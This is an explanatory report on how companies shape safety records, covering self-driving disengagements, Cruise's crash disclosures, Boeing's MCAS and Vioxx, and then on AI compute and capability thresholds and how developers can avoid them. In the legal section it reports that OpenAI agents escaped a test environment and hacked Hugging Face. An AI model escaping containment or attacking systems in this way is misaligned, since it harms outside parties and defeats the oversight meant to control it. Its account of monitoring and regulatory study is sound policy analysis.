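Only some of these companies deceived anyone. Apple told the regulator that it had changed its count, and Uber left California in full view.

### Easy miles

In 2018 Tesla began to publish quarterly safety figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. It compared the miles driven per crash with Autopilot on to the average for all American driving, and Autopilot looked several times safer. But drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than on city streets, while the national average covers every kind of road and many older cars. Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, found that much of the apparent advantage disappeared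 once he adjusted for the type of road. Tesla needed no permit for Autopilot, so the figures had no legal effect, but the same choice of roads would help a company meet a minimum-mileage requirement.

The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* argues that California's old reporting rules rewarded companies for testing self-driving cars in easier conditions. The state required a yearly count of disengagements, the moments when a self-driving system switches off, so a company that tested on the busiest streets looked worse than one that tested in quiet suburbs.

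Regulators have responded by requiring companies to operate in a representative range of conditions. California now wants test miles from "throughout" the operational design domain, and the FAA requires some night flying and a representative set of airports. These rules prevent a company from skipping a condition, but a robotaxi company could still drive 49,000 of its 50,000 miles on the easiest roads. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation agency, wanted companies to report their mileage by area, road type and time of day, which would expose a lopsided record. It also pointed out that the draft rules required no mileage reports from services that had already deployed.

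The final rules fixed that second problem. Companies must report total miles under both testing and deployment permits, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the word "throughout" will change where companies drive.

### What counts as a failure

Until this year, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements annually. The California State Assembly describes disengagements as cases where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over, but the California DMV describes the rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* explains that a test driver may take over to prevent a collision or only because one seems possible.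 Companies had to decide which of these takeovers to report.

Apple's reports show how much the disengagement rate depends on which disengagements a company counts. From April 2017 to June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles in autonomous mode. Drivers ended that mode 40,198 times and the software did so 36,359 times, or about three disengagements per mile. In July 2018 Apple began reporting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of traffic law. Over the next 56,135 miles it reported 28, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The reported rate fell more than 6,000-fold, and almost all of the fall must have come from the new definition.

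Apple explained the change to the DMV, and the narrower count was probably the better guide to safety. Apple's caution had made the earlier figure look worse, because its drivers had to take over whenever the car met an emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object. That policy also kept the hardest situations out of the autonomous miles. Press rankings placed Apple last, far behind Waymo (2019), which had reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles in 2018. People outside the companies could not tell how much of the gap was due to the cars themselves.

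Companies promoted their disengagement rates when it suited them. Waymo publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate in 2019, and a year later it said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. The following year Cruise publicised its own figure of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles, according to The Robot Report. The DMV said that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

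The 2026 rules replaced disengagements with three narrower events, which companies report on standard templates. Hard braking has a physical definition, so the car's data show whether it happened. A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it away. The company must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV used to learn of such incidents only from news reports and social media. Some were conspicuous, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road.

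The third event, a system failure that makes a test driver take over, still depends on how the company classifies the cause. The braking measure applies only during testing and on faster roads, and the DMV dropped a proposal to require companies to explain the cause of each event. A company could also improve its figure by making its cars slower to brake, which is not always safer. Still, two of the three events leave much less room for interpretation than a disengagement did.

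### What officials hear

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars first injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

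Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Senior executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging unless asked.

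| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | A video that an employee paused at the impact and did not resume | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California DMV | A video that may have frozen or gone blank at the key moment | From another agency |
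| California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services | A phone call that left out the dragging. Cruise recalls offering the video, and the commission's analyst does not. | Cruise sent the video on 19 October, after a formal request |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, with no technical trouble | They noticed the second movement and questioned Cruise about it |
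| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October |

The written reports were worse, because a bad internet connection could not explain what they left out. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A Cruise paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, wrote the first report without mentioning it. In the second report, about a week later, Cruise wrote that there were "no updates". Cruise added the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

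Cruise filed no narrative collision report with the DMV because it reasoned that the state's form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. The Assembly's account of the old rules supports that reading. A company with the widest permission therefore had to tell the state less about its crashes than one still testing.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. The Public Utilities Commission then imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and amended its incomplete reports on four other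 crashes.

A criminal case ended two months later with a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge, for which Cruise accepted responsibility, as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that anyone meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The law firm was working for Cruise, and Cruise made its admission in a deal that avoided a trial, so neither the finding nor the admission establishes what individual employees intended.

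The fines came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more. It never regained the right to operate without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the service. Any company that depends on a permit therefore has a strong reason not to hide a crash.

The reporting remedies are harder to judge. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its miles by zip code, its software updates and its traffic violations every 90 days, but the order applied only to Cruise, which soon left the business. California's new rules require companies to report crashes under every kind of permit, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Companies can therefore no longer argue that they don't have to report a crash to the state, though they could still omit details from their reports.

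### An older product's record

Aircraft makers can use an earlier model's record as evidence for a new one. When Boeing redesigned the 737 in the 1990s, the FAA accepted fewer engine-hours partly because the engines came from a very reliable family. This is reasonable if the old and new products fail in the same ways, but the next redesign, the 737 MAX, could fail in a new way.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a type it had first certified in 1967. Under its rules for changed products, the altered parts and whatever they affect must generally meet current standards, while the rest can keep its earlier approval. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

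The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. In the first design, MCAS needed readings of both the wing's angle to the air and the force of the manoeuvre, and it could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. A single angle sensor could now trigger it, and it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 and killed 157.

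Earlier 737s had a record of decades of safe flying, but no earlier 737 airliner had MCAS, so that record contained no evidence about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the fault and follow an existing 737 emergency procedure. Boeing had tested this response without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

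In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements about the range of conditions in which MCAS could act. As a result, airlines' manuals and pilot training left out MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

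The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. It required software that compares both angle sensors and acts only once per event, along with simulator training. No MAX has crashed because of MCAS since, so the repair appears to have worked.

Reform of the wider system has been weaker. The international panel wanted regulators to assess each change by its effect on the whole aircraft. In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and told the FAA to re-examine how it approves derivative aircraft. The same law required airliners approved more than two years later to have a modern crew-alerting system, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in exchange for smaller improvements. In September 2026 Boeing was still waiting for approval of one of those models, the MAX 10.

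### The missing heart attacks

A drug company controls much of what doctors learn about its trials, because it usually pays for them, runs them and helps write the articles. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of 8,076 patients compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. The article also reported that 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group, and suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart.

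The percentages came from 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen. The article left out three more heart attacks among Vioxx patients, which would have raised the ratio from 4.25 to 5. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", saying that at least two authors, both Merck employees, had known of the three cases months before publication. The omission also affected which patients seemed to be in danger, because the article had linked the extra heart attacks to a small group who already needed aspirin for their hearts, and none of the three patients belonged to that group.

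The authors replied that they had followed the plan by leaving out the three cases, which came after a cut-off date fixed in advance. That defence has merit, because a company that could choose its cut-off afterwards could pick the date that gave the result it wanted. But the plan set the cut-off for heart problems a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better. Readers of the article could not have known this.

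Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the drug and 26 among those on a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

A 2007 law required companies to register most trials of approved drugs in a public database and post the results, generally within a year. Compliance was poor at first. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials that were due, and for only 41% on time. The law would also have only partly solved the problem in Merck's case. The company gave the FDA the three extra cases in October 2000, before the article appeared, but the FDA acted slowly. The drug's label did not include the heart findings until April 2002, and in the meantime doctors relied on the article's incomplete record.

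### Moving elsewhere

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that it needed none because a person sat at the wheel. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company. Arizona required neither a testing permit nor disengagement reports. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, that Uber's system had not identified Herzberg correctly, and that Arizona's oversight was insufficient.

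The governor then suspended Uber's testing. The NTSB recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing risk, and have experts review it, before testing begins. Its recommendations are not binding, and state rules still differ widely.

California has instead limited what a company can gain by leaving. It counts out-of-state miles only for trucks, and only towards part of the total. This helps protect the threshold, but it doesn't protect people on the other state's roads. The rule also relies on the company's own account of miles that no Californian official oversaw. The California DMV twice withdrew permits from the robotaxi company Pony.ai and later restored them, and the company now operates in China, according to the Assembly's overview.

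A company can also practise on private roads or in simulation, which the old disengagement reports did not cover. Failures there stay out of the public record, but they put nobody outside the company at risk, so regulators have good reason to allow such testing.

### Misleading without meaning to

An honest record can mislead too. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the problems that arise when people use monitoring data to compare products. A count of events may not measure safety. It may lack a figure for exposure, come from different conditions, or depend on what each company is able to log. Federal crash reports have several of these faults. Some are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and they come without mileage. By June 2026 companies had reported more crashes in California (1,352) than in Texas (237),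 mainly because self-driving cars drive far more in California.

Sometimes the regulator causes the error, as in California, where permit applications report miles and crashes over different periods. The mismatch makes every applicant's record look better, whether or not the applicant is honest. Fixed definitions and matching time periods can correct this, while penalties for false statements cannot. They also make it harder for a dishonest company to manipulate its record.

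Lin and colleagues also note that the company with the best data usually has a stake in the results. Waymo could compare its crashes with those of human drivers because it knew its own mileage. They still see some value in company studies, but they want the methods open enough for outsiders to repeat the work.

### Why records are hard to fake

A serious failure usually leaves evidence outside the company's control. In Cruise's case, firefighters lifted the car off the woman, police wrote a report, and city officials noticed the car's second movement as soon as they saw the full video. More than 100 employees and several public agencies would have had to stay silent for a cover-up to work. Airliner crashes leave flight recorders and wreckage, and foreign authorities also investigate them.

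This protection is weaker for lesser events. Only the people in the car may see a test driver take over, which helps explain why companies could count disengagements so differently. With Vioxx, by contrast, families and doctors knew about each heart attack, but heart attacks are common, so nobody could tell from a single case whether the drug had caused it. Only a comparison between groups could show that, and Merck held the data.

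A company that wanted to make its crash rate look lower would find it easier to overstate its miles than to hide its crashes. Crashes produce police reports and insurance claims, but almost nobody outside the company knows how far its fleet drove or on which software. Regulators therefore need access to the vehicles' logs as well as the company's totals.

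## How do compute thresholds work, and how can they be avoided?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have set compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. Developers that pass the threshold take on legal duties, so they want to keep their count low, whereas robotaxi companies want to log more test miles. Developers keep finding ways to build better models with fewer operations, and by 2026 some frontier models fell below the higher threshold.

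### The laws and their limits

| Rule | Limit (operations) | Company-size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report at release and report serious incidents; larger companies must also follow a safety framework | In force |
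| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue | Follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | Enacted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Notify the government, share safety test results, report on security | Revoked in January 2025 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model above the limit that they were training or planned to train. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lower limit of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American state bills took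 their high compute limits from it and usually added a test of cost or revenue.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this limit or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of business users.

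California's threshold is more rigid. Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. Its developer cannot contest that status, and the state cannot extend it to smaller models. The most demanding duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review. These companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

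The final amendments narrowed the law. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and excluded models below the compute limit.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The act keeps one stricter rule, which requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

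California may soon go further. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). A lower compute limit might not have changed that, because the law defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the governor's office published recommendations that included state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting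 even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted them.

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for risk but argue that it is the best first filter, an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it early, and the company that rents out the chips could check the total without learning how the developer designed the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies and covers those that can afford to comply.

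Under their scheme, when a model passes the limit, the government should learn that it exists, and the developer should have to make a serious effort to find out what it can do. The results of that work, not the FLOP count, should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators might require some precautions at once, provided they can lift them if the tests find little danger.

User numbers and capability evaluations come too late to serve as the filter, and evaluations are expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a compute filter, regulators would have to demand thousands of evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many startups could not.

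### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because developers use cleaner data and better training methods. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion parameters.

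Her second argument is that scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not the point at which it will be able to write working malware. A legislator who picks 10^26 is therefore guessing where a dangerous ability will appear. When Hooker wrote, no released model was known to have passed that figure, so the American limit was not based on experience with models above it. She preferred limits that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk, and wanted governments to name the risks they had in mind.

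Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the limits. They argue that a crude proxy is good enough if it only selects models for testing, and they agree that it should not determine the safeguards. This answers her complaint about large but harmless models, since testing would clear them at a modest cost. But it does not answer her complaint about small, dangerous ones, which could go untested because nobody has to test a model below the limit.

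### Frontier models below the limit

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that many models used "considerably less" and reports that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the main run.

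Under California's SB 53, a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. The public loses little in this case because Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its main models anyway. But a competitor that trained its models as efficiently could legally release an equally capable one without publishing a report.

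Kaplan's disclosure covers most of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest models may still have passed 10^26, as a commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out. A single such model makes its developer a frontier developer, and the law then requires a safety framework for that model. The threshold can therefore cover the right companies while missing many of their models. It would miss a company if none of its models had needed that much compute.

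The disclosure supports Hooker more than Heim and Koessler, at least for a threshold of 10^26 operations. It is weaker evidence about the European limit of 10^25, since a model can use far fewer than 10^26 operations and still exceed that limit. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal framework that would cover developers above 10^25 operations if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

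David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because it could raise costs for smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more. According to Kaplan's figures, that does not fit most Claude models. The concern about small companies is more convincing, but a revenue or spending test like Anthropic's would exempt them.

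### How quickly a fixed limit ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer can then match last year's result with a sixth of last year's compute. If an ability first requires 10^26 operations, the number it requires t years later is

10^26 / 6^t

This falls to 10^25 when 6^t equals 10, which happens after ln(10)/ln(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The same 10,000 A100 chips that would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations show what this means in practice:

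| Time since the ability first appeared | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About a year |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 9 weeks |
| 15 months | 10^25 | 5 weeks |
| 24 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| 31 months | 10^24 | Under 4 days |

The estimate comes from benchmark scores, and efficiency could improve faster or slower for a particular dangerous ability. If it improved only threefold a year, the compute needed would take about 25 months to fall tenfold. At either rate, a fixed limit in effect becomes more lenient each year. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in late 2028 would match one trained with about 3.6 × 10^27 in late 2026.

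Heim and Koessler expected this drift but thought it would be gradual enough for regulators to manage. They also noted that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so more and more companies would pass any fixed limit, including companies far behind the leaders. If tests of models just above the limit kept finding little danger, regulators could raise it and concentrate on the largest models.

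Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To detect new abilities when they first appear, a regulator needs to watch only the most advanced models, so the threshold can rise with them. Tracking a dangerous ability after that requires lowering the threshold to cover ever smaller training runs, eventually including those at companies and universities with no safety staff. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long.

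Regulators may need to raise the limit as more models pass it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated the growth in training compute and forecast that 103 to 306 models would have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would have passed 10^26. Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on the second range. He wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and such forecasts have to rely on these estimates for companies that publish no figures. The range for 10^25 still looks plausible, though perhaps towards its lower end, because developers can use efficiency gains to train more models as well as smaller ones.

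### Ways around the count

Many techniques that lower a FLOP count are ordinary engineering. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", usually because the student is cheaper to run. Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 10^25. The student may have much of the teacher's ability with a twentieth of the operations. Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would cover producing the teacher's answers, but this is usually much less than the compute used to train the teacher.

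The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Such a clause works when a company distils its own model and keeps records, but it does much less when a company secretly trains on the answers of a competitor's model. In its framework, Anthropic therefore calls for channels through which developers can report unauthorised distillation to the government and to each other.

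Training after the main run raises a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count, partly because at the time it usually added about 1% to the main run's compute, and at most 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. Later training has since become a larger source of ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after the main run, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. California and the EU both count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

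Lawmakers who use compute thresholds must also decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model using more than a set amount of compute and spending more than $10 million, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both rules exempt the many businesses that make small adjustments. But several companies could modify a model in turn, each staying below the limit, and together change it a great deal.

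Separate entities could also divide the work from the start. One company might run the main training with 7 × 10^25 operations and sell the result to a second, which adds 5 × 10^25. Neither has performed 10^26 operations, but the model has taken 1.2 × 10^26. California's definition counts the original run together with later modifications to a "preceding" model, so the second company is probably covered. The first probably is not, since the model it trained stayed below the limit. The law combines revenue only among affiliates, which stops a large company from avoiding the law through a subsidiary but leaves out the revenue of independent partners. Counting all the compute used on a model, whoever owns it, would close more of the gap than counting each company's compute separately.

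A developer can also train several specialised models, each below the limit, and sell them as one service with software that sends each request to the right model. Customers would get the models' combined abilities.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems when it takes more of them. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards the threshold. Transformer's article suggests counting reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, or even the compute spent when people use the model. Reinforcement learning is easy to include because it is part of training, but the developer cannot total the compute spent during use before release, because it depends on how long each customer lets the model run.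 A regulator would do better to test the model at the highest setting that customers can buy.

Developers cannot avoid California's compute threshold by using whole-number arithmetic instead of decimals, because the law counts "integer or floating-point operations". However, it does not adjust for precision, so a calculation on short numbers counts the same as one on longer numbers.

### Who does the counting

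All these rules start from a compute total that the developer calculates. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for calculating it, although they thought the details mattered little when compute was growing fourfold a year. The details matter more for a company whose model is near the limit, because its choices about how to count failed runs, experiments and synthetic data could put the model above or below it.

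The argument that outsiders can check the total has also weakened. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily which model each chip was training. If a developer has its own data centres, no cloud company can see even that much. According to Kaplan, outside researchers who estimated the compute behind Claude usually overestimated it. The LessWrong post raises a related worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs far less than 10^26 operations, a government or company could train one on a cluster too small to be monitored.

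Transformer's article argues that secret training is very unlikely because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This argument was reasonable in 2024, and it still applies to the largest developers, whose employees would know about the lie and could report it. But it depends on frontier training staying expensive, so it weakens as compute requirements fall.

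Governments have tried several ways of checking how much compute developers use. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity, whether or not they had trained a model on them. SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to CSIS. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. The most useful addition would be an independent audit of the computing logs for any model that a large developer reports as just below the limit, because a small error or a convenient assumption would change whether such a model falls under it.

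### Changing the number

Some fixes require only that regulators can change the limit quickly. In the EU, the Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a similar power, but legislators replaced it with an annual report. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the legislature acted on it during 2027, the change might take effect the following January, a year after the recommendation. At the sixfold rate, a limit that was right when the department proposed it would then be six times too high.

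LawAI, a legal research group, predicted in its comments on the draft California report on frontier AI that legislators would leave out mechanisms for updating compute thresholds unless somebody campaigned for them. It also warned that a threshold can cover models that have proved harmless while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would rise automatically as runs grew. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But developers rarely publish their compute totals, so a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered. A single much larger run would also exempt many models that had been covered, even though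 they were no safer than before.

Some drafts of SB 1047 instead covered models whose abilities were similar to those of a model above the compute limit. This would include efficient models, distilled models and models built jointly by several companies, because it doesn't depend on how a model was made. Transformer's article calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as necessary. However, a developer below the limit loses the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive, because it may have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing.

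## How do capability thresholds work, and how can they be gamed?

Under a capability threshold, a developer names a dangerous ability, tests whether its model has it, and adds safeguards if the model has or might have it. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by making its model more efficient, as it could with a FLOP limit, because the threshold does not depend on computation. But test results are easier to dispute than a FLOP count, and the developer usually writes the threshold, picks the tests and judges the results.

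Companies set most of these thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's is the easiest to trace from the definition of a threshold to its consequences, because in August 2026 the company announced that one of its models might have reached the highest level.

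### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because the model could do harm from inside the company.

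A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tests for these abilities with automated tests, which it can run often, and with slower methods, such as trials by outside experts. Its staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation to senior management, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

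The safety margin comes from the standard of proof, since OpenAI does not wait for tests to show that a model has reached a level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this on several days of internal tests and on expert judgement. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI published no scores and no pass mark, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra was just short of the definition or far below it.

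The company then restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights more strongly and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Automated monitors now checked Astra whenever it used tools. If they flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

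These are serious burdens, but the threshold was not their only cause. OpenAI also cited the escape in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, and said Astra was not involved. The company might have tightened its security after that incident anyway. The finding also did not keep Astra off the market for long, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Who sets the bar

Company frameworks came before the laws that now refer to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

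SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it. But the law doesn't specify how capable a model must be before safeguards apply, or how good the safeguards must be, so a developer can comply more easily if it sets a lax threshold.

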